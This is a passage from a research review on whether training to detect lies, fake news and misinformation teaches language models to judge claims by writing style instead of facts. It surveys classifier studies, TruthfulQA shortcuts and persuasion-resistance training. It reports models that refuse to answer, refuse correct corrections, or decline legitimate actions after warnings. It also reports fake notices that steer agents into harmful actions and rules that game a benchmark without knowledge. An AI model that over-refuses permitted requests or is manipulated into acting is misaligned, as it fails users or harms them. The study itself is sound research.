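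The classifiers showed the same contrast. Velutharambath and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of a class's texts that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. They averaged F1 over honest and deceptive texts. On this measure, guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. On an older collection of opinions on topics such as abortion and euthanasia, a fine-tuned BERT-family language model scored close to 0.8, and simpler classifiers that used only the measured cues also did well. On the second German version and the English version of DeFaBel, both kinds of classifier scored close to 0.5. On the first German version, they did worse than guessing when tested on new topics.

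Four general-purpose language models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini) did no better on DeFaBel. Given a simple instruction to judge the author's intent, they labelled most texts honest. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the smaller models label more texts deceptive but did not improve their judgment. The best scores on DeFaBel were between 0.53 and 0.57, excluding one setting where a model called everything deceptive. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were not much better. However, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.75 or more on two of the older collections when the instructions included examples similar to the text being judged.

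These models are old now, and a newer one might detect signals that they missed. But the analysis of individual cues, which doesn't depend on the models, also found none. The results suggest that this kind of writing contains few signals for a judge to find.

### What the models relied on instead

Velutharambath and colleagues also asked the models to explain their verdicts, and sorted the explanations that Mistral-7B gave for its mistakes. When the model wrongly called an honest text deceptive, its most common explanation was that the text misrepresented facts or science. It had treated an honest mistake as a lie, even though its instructions included a warning that authors might hold false beliefs. When it wrongly called a deceptive text honest, its explanations often mentioned factual accuracy, a coherent account or an honest tone.

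So the model seems to have used both content and style. Relying on facts is appropriate for truthfulness training, although it was wrong for this task. But the model's factual knowledge was poor. One participant wrote, knowing it was false, that camels store water in their humps and that the idea that they store fat is "a common misconception!" Mistral-7B labelled the text honest and described the claim as a fact. Velutharambath and colleagues observe that the model often accepted false statements that sounded plausible or confident. They didn't test the same statements in hedged wording, so the error about camels may have come from missing knowledge rather than the confident wording. A model's explanation of its verdict can also differ from what caused it.

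### Whether higher stakes would reveal more

One objection is that DeFaBel removed the conditions that make lies detectable. Arguing for a false theory of camel humps is not very stressful, even with a small bonus and a promised audience. Participants also had to be persuasive, and people can use the same persuasive techniques whether or not they believe their position. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to lies with serious consequences, and that the absence of significant correlations could reflect their choice of cues or how they collected the texts. DePaulo and colleagues found that motivation strengthens cues to deception, which supports the objection.

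Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the older collections had low stakes too. Velutharambath and colleagues infer that classifiers succeeded on those collections by exploiting regularities in the data, but some of these regularities might be real signs of lying about opinions. A person who defends their own view on abortion can draw on their life and feelings, and in the collection where classifiers did best, honest texts contained more self-references. Someone who explains camel anatomy has little reason to mention themselves, whether or not they are lying. If so, self-references would help identify lies about personal opinions but not about facts.

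Truthfulness training is mostly about factual claims, so DeFaBel matches it more closely than courtroom testimony or opinions on moral questions do. DeFaBel would be a poor guide to a fraudster's letters or a suspect's statement to the police. Researchers have few such texts to study, partly because it is hard to establish who was lying.

### Why a sign of lying need not be a sign of falsehood

Even a reliable sign of lying might not help a model detect false claims, because many people who make false claims believe them. For example, someone may invent a rumour about a vaccine that thousands of others repeat in good faith, and a fact-checker would label every copy false.

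A simple calculation shows how much this weakens a cue. Suppose that everyone who makes a true claim is sincere, and that sincere people write in the same way whether they are right or wrong. Let a be the share of lies that contain the cue, b the share of sincere statements that contain it, and p the share of false claims that are lies. Then

share of false claims with the cue = p · a + (1 − p) · b

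difference between false and true claims = p · (a − b)

A cue that appeared in 60% of lies and 40% of sincere statements would be stronger than any in the table above. If every false claim were a lie, the cue would appear in 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones. In a set with equal numbers of each, a claim with the cue would then have a 60% chance of being false. If only one false claim in ten were a lie and the rest were sincere mistakes, the cue would appear in 42% of false claims, and the chance would fall to 51%.

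The assumption that sincere people write the same way whether they are right or wrong is the weak point, especially for hedging. Unsure people hedge more and make more mistakes, so hedges could be more common in honest mistakes than in true claims, even though liars don't use more of them. The strength of this link depends on how well people know the limits of their knowledge. It would be strong among witnesses who are careful to say when they didn't get a good look. It would be weak among people who are certain of a popular misconception, such as that camels store water in their humps, because they have no reason to add "I think".

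Research on lying compares people who believe what they say with people who don't, so it can't show how strong the link is between style and truth. Raza and colleagues suggest that hedged assertions are a pattern of misinformation, but testing this requires fact-checked claims. Fake news provides many such claims, though its style also reflects its publisher and genre.

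## Classifiers trained on labelled fake news

Classifiers that label news articles as real or fake provide the most direct evidence that training on truth labels can teach a model to judge by style. Most are small language models such as BERT, fine-tuned on a few hundred to a few thousand articles. They are far narrower than today's assistants, but researchers can more easily trace a wrong verdict to its cause by changing the training data.

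### What style separates in news

An article's style can reveal a lot about its publisher but very little about whether it is true. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) collected 1,627 articles that nine political publishers put out on seven weekdays before the 2016 US election. Three publishers were mainstream and six were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided), with three on the left and three on the right. BuzzFeed journalists fact-checked the articles, and the researchers counted an article as fake if it was mostly false or a mixture of true and false. They trained classifiers on stylistic features such as function words, readability, paragraph length and the amount of quotation, and tested them on publishers left out of the training data.

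They scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision (how often the classifier is right when it assigns a label) with recall (the share of that class it finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision was 0.69 and recall 0.89 for distinguishing hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones, giving an F1 of 0.78. For distinguishing fake articles from real ones, precision was 0.43 and recall 0.49. The resulting F1 of 0.46 was lower than the 0.56 that would come from labelling every article fake.

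The fake-news test used only articles from hyperpartisan publishers, because the mainstream ones had published almost nothing false. This made the test much harder to pass by accident. In the full collection, 291 of the 299 fake articles came from hyperpartisan publishers, so a rule that rejected everything from those publishers would reject 97% of the fake articles and accept 64% of the true ones. That gives an excellent d' of about 2.3, even though the rule would reject all 458 true articles from hyperpartisan publishers along with the fake ones.

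Some datasets label the publisher instead of the claim. Francis (2024), in *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics*, compared 41,172 articles labelled this way. Non-credible news was generally more abstract and technical than credible news, contrary to the stereotype, but the stylistic differences depended on the topic. Credible news about the economy was more narrative than non-credible news (a large difference, d = 0.87), while credible health news was slightly less narrative (d = 0.41). A classifier trained on one topic could therefore learn a rule that fails on another. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examines whether style explains why language models doubt real entertainment news.

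### Recognising the writer instead of the falsehood

If classifiers detect fake news by its publishers' habits, they should struggle when the same writer produces both the true and the false text. Schuster, Shah and colleagues tested this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), using a classifier built on Grover, a language model trained on news. After fine-tuning, the classifier was 95% accurate at distinguishing human-written articles from articles with a single machine-written sentence at the end.

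Schuster and colleagues then had Grover write all the added sentences as answers to questions about CNN articles, and people labelled each answer true or false. The classifier's accuracy fell to 71%, compared with 51% for always giving the more common label. Part of its remaining success came from length, since a single error made an answer false and longer answers had more room for errors. Its accuracy was 62% on false answers of up to ten words. In another test, they reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding or deleting words such as "not". The classifier scored 53% when they changed two statements per article.

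The opposite problem arises when all the text by one writer has the same label. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten classifiers on real news by people, fake news by people and fake news by ChatGPT. The training data contained no real news by ChatGPT, so text in a machine-written style was always labelled fake. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to paraphrase real articles. On celebrity news, a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa classified 81% of the originals as real, but only 24% of the paraphrases. The other nine classified between 31% and 58% of the paraphrases as real.

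The gap in the training data caused most of these false rejections. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real articles to the training data, the RoBERTa classifier accepted 91% of the paraphrases in the test, and the other classifiers accepted at least 89%. RoBERTa also caught 84% of human-written fake news, up from 78%. The before-and-after comparison doesn't cover machine-written fake news, so the retrained classifiers may have become too lenient towards it.

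In the celebrity news, ChatGPT's fake articles contained fewer hedges than both the real and the fake articles written by humans. A classifier trained on this data might learn to associate a lack of hedges with fake news. Raza and colleagues, by contrast, list hedged assertions as a pattern of misinformation. What a classifier learns about hedges may therefore depend on the source of its fake examples.

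### Fake news in the style of a reputable outlet

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested how deliberately disguising an article's style affects fake-news detection. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real articles in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. They then tested ten trained classifiers and three prompted language models with no fake-news training on the rewritten articles. The table shows how many points F1 fell, averaged over the real and fake classes.

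| Dataset | Trained classifiers | Prompted language models |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 9 to 15 | 21 to 30 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 3 to 6 | 9 to 28 |
| LUN (mostly politics) | 13 to 32 | 11 to 38 |

The fall of 38 points was for Llama 2, one of the prompted models, though later papers often quote it as a result about fake-news detectors in general. The largest fall for a trained classifier was 32 points, and on celebrity news the trained classifiers' performance hardly fell. The fake articles in LUN are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which have distinctive styles. Wu and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on them learn to rely more on style, which fits the theory of shortcuts.

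Their remedy, SheepDog, trains a classifier on several versions of each article. GPT-3.5 rewrites every training article once in a sober tone ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and once in a lurid one ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). Training then minimises the sum of three losses:

loss = L(news) + L(style) + L(reasons)

L(news) penalises wrong verdicts on the original article. L(style) penalises any difference between the verdict on the original and the verdicts on its two rewrites, which change the tone. L(reasons) trains the classifier to predict why an article is fake. GPT-3.5 picks these reasons from a list of four, which includes a lack of credible sources.

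On the disguised LUN articles, SheepDog raised the F1 of a RoBERTa classifier from 52 to 86. The gains were smaller on politics (76 to 81) and celebrity news (71 to 74), where disguising the articles had lowered F1 less. Nearly all of the improvement came from the rewrites. The LUN score was 53 without them and 85 without the reasons. SheepDog also matched or beat the best rival on undisguised articles, so making the classifier less sensitive to style did not make it less accurate.

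But a classifier can give consistent verdicts without judging truth. L(style) discourages the classifier from relying on tone, but it may instead rely on other features that survive rewriting, such as the topic or the names of the people involved.

### Reversing the link between style and truth

A classifier's score on disguised articles is hard to interpret because disguise changes many things at once. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) isolated particular cues, made each one match the labels perfectly in training, and then reversed the match in the test. For example, if all the false texts in training were informal and all the true ones formal, then in the test the false texts were formal and the true ones informal. A classifier that relied only on tone would score 0%, and one that relied only on content would do as well as usual.

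They used 16 datasets, with at most 1,000 texts from each. Fourteen were existing collections of fake news, rumours and other misinformation. Wan and colleagues built the other two, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, from question-and-answer datasets. They turned each question and its answer into a statement, such as "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972", and made false versions by substituting a wrong answer.

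Some of the cues were already in the data. The researchers sorted texts by sentiment, topic, subjective or neutral style, and perplexity (how unpredictable a language model finds the wording), then picked training and test texts that paired these cues with opposite labels. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on an equal number of randomly chosen texts. With subjective style as the cue, the accuracy of a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa fell on eight datasets, stayed the same on five and rose on three. On the 92 test claims from NQ-Misinfo, it fell from 47% to 0%. Some of the other test sets were tiny, and one of the three increases was from one correct answer out of two to two out of two.

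Sorting existing texts leaves few examples and can't separate a cue from the other features that occur with it. Wan and colleagues therefore also had Llama 3 rewrite the texts to add cues. It made them positive or negative, formal or informal, or simple or complex in vocabulary, and rewrote them in the voice of a young or old person, or of a man or a woman. It also reworded them in three general ways. In 91% of cases, experts who compared texts before and after rewriting could tell whether they stated the same fact, which suggests that rewriting mostly preserved the content. The general rewording is less reliable, because one of its prompts asked for a news story and led Llama 3 to invent details.

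On ordinary texts, the DeBERTa classifier averaged 80.2% across the 16 datasets. The table shows its average with each cue reversed, and then with each of three remedies.

| Cue | Cue reversed | With paraphrase | With factual summary | With neutral sentiment or tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewording | 11.2% | 30.2% | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
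| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| Age of the writer | 74.6% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
| Gender of the writer | 74.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% | 72.8% |

When tone was the cue, the classifier was right only 7% of the time, so it must have relied almost entirely on tone. Three classifiers designed to resist misleading features did little better, and were right 9% to 15% of the time. The age and gender cues had little effect, but experts couldn't detect them in the rewritten texts, so the classifier had little to learn from.

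These results show that the training labels caused the reliance on style. The averages combine training sets in which formal texts were true with sets in which they were false, and the classifiers learned whichever rule the labels supported. A classifier with a fixed preference for formal prose would have done well on only one kind of set. The classifiers also became better at recognising the cue. After training on truth labels with sentiment as the cue, the DeBERTa classifier's accuracy on two ordinary sentiment tests rose by up to 26.7%, although its training included no sentiment labels.

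These drops in accuracy are close to the worst possible case, because the training data contained no formal falsehoods or informal truths, and real data usually has some of both. When Wan and colleagues mixed such texts into the training data for one dataset, accuracy rose sharply. The BERT and DeBERTa classifiers also kept the language model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. They could therefore use only what the language model already represented, which might capture tone better than facts.

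### Removing style before judging

In all three remedies in the table, a language model rewrites every training and test text to remove the cue that the classifier would otherwise learn. The paraphrase only restates the text. The summary keeps the facts and leaves out sentiment and intonation. The neutral version overwrites the cue, for instance by making positive and negative texts emotionally neutral.

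Wan and colleagues report relative gains of up to 838%, the largest being a rise from 6.8% to 63.9%, but most scores in the table stayed at or below 50%, the level expected from guessing. Paraphrasing worked best against unusual vocabulary, because it tends to replace uncommon words. It barely helped against sentiment, which it tends to preserve. Combining methods worked better. On a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, neutral rewriting raised DeBERTa's accuracy with the sentiment cue to 44.8%, and adding a summary raised it to 69.2%. Where the cue was weak, as with age and gender, rewriting lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

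This approach could be risky for hedges, since a summary that drops the word "may" can turn a true claim into a false one.

### Whether the classifiers had anything but style to learn

These classifiers may have relied on style because they had no access to facts. A small language model can't look up whether a politician said something last week, so it has to judge by style or guess. Wan and colleagues found support for this on NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, where the wording gives few clues. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing there, even with ordinary training data. Access to sources also helped people. In the test with Grover's answers, a volunteer who saw only the articles scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the classifier, while another who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. Each score comes from one person, but the gap is large.

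If the objection is right, a model with more knowledge should be harder to mislead. Wan and colleagues describe two prompted language models as robust, which seems to confirm this, but the models' average scores can't rule out a strong preference for one style. Llama 3 averaged 58.8% on ordinary texts and 53% to 57% on the rewritten ones. A prompted model that accepted every formal text and rejected every informal one would average 50%, because it would score 0% when the formal texts were false and the informal ones true, and 100% when this was reversed.

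Studies that test only the misleading pairing find large effects in prompted models. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) gave the disguised articles from the SheepDog study to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the most damaging set of disguises, every model scored below 50% on every dataset. Llama 3's accuracy on LUN fell from 87% to 37%, and the models remained just as confident. In a separate comparison, sensational rewrites caused most of the harm and sober ones caused little. Singh and colleagues note that sensational prose might make the models worse at any task, but they didn't test this.

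Larger models had the same weakness. *MANTIS* (2026) compares seven prompted models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on fake articles in a mainstream style and real ones in a tabloid style. On political news, DeepSeek's F1 fell from 80 on ordinary articles to 61 on these, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 fell from 80 to 59. The trained BERT classifier's F1 fell only from 87 to 81. More knowledge raised scores on ordinary articles but didn't make the drops smaller.

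However, the models in these tests had little chance to use knowledge. Those in *MANTIS* had to answer with one word, without reasoning or searching the web, and may have known nothing about the events in the articles. With search, a model could compare a claim with other documents, so it would rely less on style, but style could also influence which documents it trusted.

### The same model before and after training

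The prompted models weren't trained on fake-news labels, so such training can't explain their sensitivity to style. They may have learned it from their pretraining text or from their later training as assistants.

*MANTIS* had a different purpose, but its results allow a comparison of one model with and without training on truth labels. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on original articles together with the rewrites that mislead it most. To measure the effect of the rewrites, they also trained a version on the original articles alone. They tested the model without this training too, using the same prompt. The last column gives the share of initially correct verdicts that changed after at least one of three rewrites, which altered the writing style, emotion or framing.

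| Llama 3.1 | F1, original articles | F1, style swapped | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, prompted only | 70.9 | 52.2 | 46.2% |
| Politics, trained on labels | 93.0 | 88.7 | 11.8% |
| Celebrities, prompted only | 52.6 | 47.3 | 34.9% |
| Celebrities, trained on labels | 77.7 | 75.3 | 9.1% |

Training on truth labels made the model much less sensitive to these changes in style, even without rewrites in the training data. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on labelled articles. The model's F1 on disguised articles rose from 33 to 37 for politics, from 26 to 48 for celebrity news and from 33 to 34 for LUN. They report scores only for disguised articles, so it isn't clear whether the gap between disguised and ordinary articles shrank.

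This is consistent with the experiments in which classifiers learned from labels to follow tone. In those experiments style matched the labels perfectly, whereas in ordinary collections of news it matches them only partly. A model that already tends to classify tabloid prose as fake may learn from real articles that other features are more useful. But those features needn't be facts. An F1 of 93 on political news, from a model that can't look anything up, suggests that it learned to recognise the kinds of stories that tend to be fake in that dataset. The political test set also has only 90 articles.

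The comparison shows little about whether a model judges claims by their hedging, because the rewriting model in *MANTIS* was instructed to keep the degree of certainty unchanged. A model that rejected every claim containing "might" could pass the test, since "might" would normally appear in both versions.

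## Language models trained to reject false claims

A small news classifier can rarely check a story, so it has little besides style to use. A chat model has learned many more facts, and developers can train it to answer a false claim with a correction instead of a label. The model then has a better basis than style for judging claims, but its training data can still contain the same stylistic clues to which claims are false.

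### The case for teaching patterns

Raza and colleagues train a model on a small set of labelled falsehoods so that it will resist others, a method they call model immunisation by analogy with vaccines. They argue that the training should target patterns of language, because new false claims appear faster than anyone can collect and correct them. Deleting one falsehood from the training data also does not remove the template it follows. A model may correctly answer a question about the Earth's shape, yet still write flat-Earth arguments on request.

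Raza and colleagues list six patterns: hedged assertions, false presuppositions ("When did the government admit the cover-up?"), invented citations, emotional language in place of evidence, false balance between fringe and mainstream views, and hints that one event caused another because it came first. Some of these, such as invented citations, are faults of content rather than style. They illustrate the patterns with examples but don't count how often each appears in true claims. Research on lying gives little reason to expect hedges to be more common in false claims, since liars use no more words of uncertainty than truth-tellers.

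Misinformation written by language models may differ from misinformation written by people. Kanaan and colleagues had two models write about the same topics twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to produce misinformation. The misinformation contained about 0.9 to 1.7 vague expressions per paragraph, such as "some experts", "many residents" and "in recent months", while the neutral texts contained none. If a developer used these texts as false and true training examples, a model could tell them apart almost perfectly by vagueness alone. The same cue might not work well on falsehoods written by people.

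### What immunisation taught the models

The false claims in the immunisation experiment came from a collection of fact-checked political statements and from fact-checking organisations such as Health Feedback and Snopes. The truthful examples came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and gave the model no true claims to judge. Raza and colleagues say that this setup trains "response behavior rather than true–false classification".

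They also varied the dose of falsehoods for one model, Mistral-7B. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Falsehoods in the training mix | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

When the share of falsehoods rose from 10% to 20%, the model rejected slightly more false claims but did no better on TruthfulQA and worse on MMLU. The extra falsehoods may have made it more likely to reject claims without making it better at telling true claims from false ones, but the rise in rejections was only three claims out of 200.

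In another experiment, the only falsehoods in the training data were about health. The model then rejected 84% of unseen false claims about health and an average of 65% of those about politics and science. Raza and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned patterns that carry over between subjects. A general tendency to reject claims, or to reject anything phrased like an online rumour, would also carry over. The lower rate outside health suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to health. The test would need to include true claims about politics and science to tell these explanations apart.

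Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines, even with someone who wants to learn about them, and they call for research on how much such training is too much. But a model that rejected everything could do well on all the new benchmarks they propose, which would test whether a model refuses to endorse falsehoods, refuses to write them, corrects false premises, and does so for unfamiliar kinds of misinformation.

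The idea also appears in a medical journal article that Kanaan and colleagues cite, "Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation", by Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026). Over-rejection would be especially harmful in medicine, because careful medical advice is full of words like "may" and "usually".

### TruthfulQA as a measure of truthfulness

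The average gain of 12.4 points on TruthfulQA is the main evidence that the immunised models became better at separating truth from falsehood. *TruthfulQA* (2021) consists of 817 questions in 38 categories. People answered 94% of them truthfully, while the best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully. Because the questions elicit misconceptions, the correct answer is often a denial.

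This gives the true answers a recognisable style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined a newer version with 790 questions, each paired with one true and one false answer. They built a style-only baseline, which is a classifier that sees only stylistic features and so measures how far style alone predicts the labels. It used six features of the answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
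- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

The classifier was right 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The number of negations mattered most to its accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without that feature. According to the online summary of *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

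A model that has learned to answer claims with "No, that's false" could therefore score higher on TruthfulQA without learning any facts or getting better at applying them. Immunisation teaches such answers, so some of the 12.4 points may come from the same readiness to reject claims that raised the rejection rate. The size of this effect is unknown, partly because Raza and colleagues tested their models on the full 817 questions instead of the 790 pairs. Namjoo and colleagues also point out that a denial is often the right answer to a question about a misconception, so negation is part of an answer's content as well as its style.

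An older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a different weakness. It offered one correct answer among several wrong ones, many of which paraphrased each other. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct answer, so a model can rule out both. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules like this could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with the two-answer version that Namjoo and colleagues later examined. Evans and colleagues also noted that the original method scored the probability of each answer separately, while the rules work when a model sees all the options together.

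Even the new version can be partly solved without the questions. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chandak and others, in which a small language model trained only on the answers chose correctly 83% of the time. This figure overstates the role of style, because many answers state a complete fact. Anyone who knows that chameleons don't change colour mainly for camouflage can recognise a true answer on the subject without reading the question.

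The true answers in TruthfulQA also contain slightly more hedging than the false ones. A model trained on these answers might learn to treat hedging as a sign of truth, whereas one that learned the patterns listed by Raza and colleagues would treat it as a sign of falsehood.

Namjoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models to tell true answers from false ones, leaving the language models unchanged. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the styles reversed, so that the false answer was longer and contained negations and hedges, while the true answer was a bare positive statement. They also tested them on a second set of 131 pairs with natural wording. They repeated the training on the 476 pairs that remained after they removed those that did most to make style predictive. The table shows accuracy for four of the nine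 models and for the style-only baseline.

| Source of the classifier's input | Reversed style, all pairs | Reversed style, cleaned pairs | Natural style, all pairs | Natural style, cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
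| Six stylistic features | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

The Llama classifier did much worse than guessing on the reversed pairs, so it must have relied heavily on style. Cleaning the training data significantly improved accuracy on these pairs for five of the nine models. The smaller size of the cleaned set doesn't explain this, because the Llama classifier scored only 24.2% when trained on 476 randomly chosen pairs. Truth labels from a respected benchmark can therefore teach a classifier to judge by style. Only the small classifier on top of the language model was trained, so this result may not extend to a language model fine-tuned on the same answers. The reversed pairs also changed negation, hedging and length together, so the effect of hedging alone is unclear.

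### Training models to accept as well as resist

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models on conversations in which another speaker was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

To create the conversations, they had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some argumentative and some compliant, which produced a tree of possible conversations. Each reply received a score:

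score = (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) + total score of the replies that follow it

A reply earned credit for leading the conversation towards the right answer, even if it only expressed disagreement. Preference training then made the model more likely to give the higher-scoring of two replies. One version used only cases where the model should resist, another used only cases where it should accept, and a third used equal numbers of both.

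The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first column comes from FARM, a collection of questions with arguments for wrong answers. The other two columns show how often the model ended with the right answer in trivia conversations.

| Training | Misled on FARM | Right when the other speaker is wrong | Right when the other speaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
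| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The resist-only model does best on FARM, which contains only false arguments, but worst in the trivia conversations, because it almost never accepts a correction. Some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also became much worse at accepting correct answers after resist-only training. These results are good evidence that a test with only false claims can give a high score to a model that rejects almost every correction. Immunisation also trains models only to reject the claims they are given.

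Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked what made the balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B change its answer. They trained a logistic regression to predict its decisions from the probabilities it gave the two answers, its uncertainty, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the new answer was correct. The regression predicted 96.4% of the decisions correctly. Only the two probabilities were statistically significant, and a regression using only those two predicted 95.9% correctly. The model switched when it found the new answer likely and its old one unlikely, and the speakers' confidence added almost nothing to the prediction.

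This result gives the most support to the view that truthfulness training can teach a model to judge claims by content. But it covers only one model, and there is no matching analysis from before the training, so the model may never have relied on how confident an argument sounded. If the probabilities were measured after the model read the argument, a confident tone could also have influenced it indirectly by making the answer seem more likely. Both sample conversations in the paper consist of emphatic assertions, so the model may have seen few hedged arguments.

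### Warnings and paired notices

A warning in the prompt can make a model more cautious without any training. The messages Kanaan and colleagues tested on machine-written stories mostly moved the threshold, but some also changed discrimination. Examples of machine-written misinformation lowered Gemma-2-27B's AUC by 0.072. A general instruction to be sceptical raised GPT-OSS-20B's AUC from 0.726 to 0.821, but also raised c by 1.36.

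The main experiment used 196 false notices that called for an action, such as paying a fee or going to a different polling place. Each had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. The model rated each notice and was then asked to carry out the action with simulated tools. A warning improved the AUC of the ratings in all five models, but its main effect on actions was to make the models less likely to act on any notice, false or genuine. With the warning, Gemini-3.6-Flash took 7% of the harmful actions instead of 29%, and its legitimate actions also fell from 89% to 48%. If acting on a notice counts as accepting it, d' fell from 1.78 to 1.43 for Gemini-3.6-Flash and from 1.08 to 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B.

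Fine-tuning did better. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models on their balanced mix of false and genuine notices, and a control version of each model on genuine notices only. They tested the models on 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates, and the values of d' are rough because many of the rates are close to 100%.

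| Model and training | Harmful actions | Legitimate actions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 77.5% | 97.5% | 1.20 | −1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, genuine only | 97.2% | 99.5% | 0.66 | −2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, false and genuine | 27.3% | 96.6% | 2.43 | −0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 86.8% | 97.5% | 0.84 | −1.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B, genuine only | 98.7% | 99.3% | 0.23 | −2.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B, false and genuine | 15.5% | 83.9% | 2.01 | +0.01 |

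Training on both kinds of notice made the models more cautious and much better at telling the attacks from the genuine requests. Llama took slightly fewer legitimate actions as a result, and Gemma took considerably fewer. The control versions of both models, trained only on notices they should act on, did the opposite of the resist-only versions and acted on almost everything, including the attacks.

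The benefit depended partly on asking the models to rate each notice before acting. Without this step, the trained Llama model took 70.9% of the harmful actions and the trained Gemma model took 43.8%, although both took at least 99% of the legitimate ones. The Llama result varied so much between training runs that the improvement over the control could have been due to chance.

### What the pairs leave open

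The genuine notices show that the models didn't just learn to refuse. They also show that the models didn't learn a rule based on the tool, because each genuine training example used the same kind of action as the false example it was paired with. But the two notices in a pair could differ in many other ways.

The paper gives one training pair in full. In the false notice, a university announces that it is closing for two weeks and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 PM that day. The genuine notice is a single sentence reminding students that registration for the volunteer fair is open. The false notice is also longer, more urgent and more threatening, so a model could get both right by learning to reject urgent threats.

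The university doesn't exist, so the model can't use factual knowledge to tell these two notices apart and has to rely on their content and wording. A demand for a one-time security code is suspicious however polite the wording. An urgent tone is weaker evidence, because real organisations also send urgent reminders. The trained Gemma model failed to complete 16% of the legitimate requests, and it would help to know whether these were the more urgent ones.

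People wrote many of the real attacks in the test, while a language model wrote the training notices, so the trained models can't have relied only on quirks of that language model's prose. But scam messages also tend to use urgency and threats, so a model that had learned to distrust those features would pass the test too.

Kanaan and colleagues tested style separately, using models without the fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o add typical signs of a scam to 395 false notices, including spelling mistakes, generic greetings, capital letters and urgent wording, without changing the claims or requested actions. Two annotators agreed that 55 of 60 sampled rewrites preserved the meaning and the request. The models' average credibility rating fell by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, with drops ranging from 0.39 points for Gemini-3.6-Flash to 1.40 for Qwen3-14B, but the rate of harmful actions fell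 by only 4.8 percentage points.

Even without training to reject misinformation, these models therefore respond to style when they judge a notice, though much less when they act. But the researchers added scam cues only to false notices, where lower ratings are an improvement. If the same cues lowered the ratings of genuine notices by as much, they would make the models more skeptical of both kinds of notice without making them better at telling the two apart.

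### How instruction tuning changes the effect of style

Training can change how a model responds to style even when the training isn't meant to improve truthfulness. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests. They took questions that each model could answer correctly, added a paragraph arguing for a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer.

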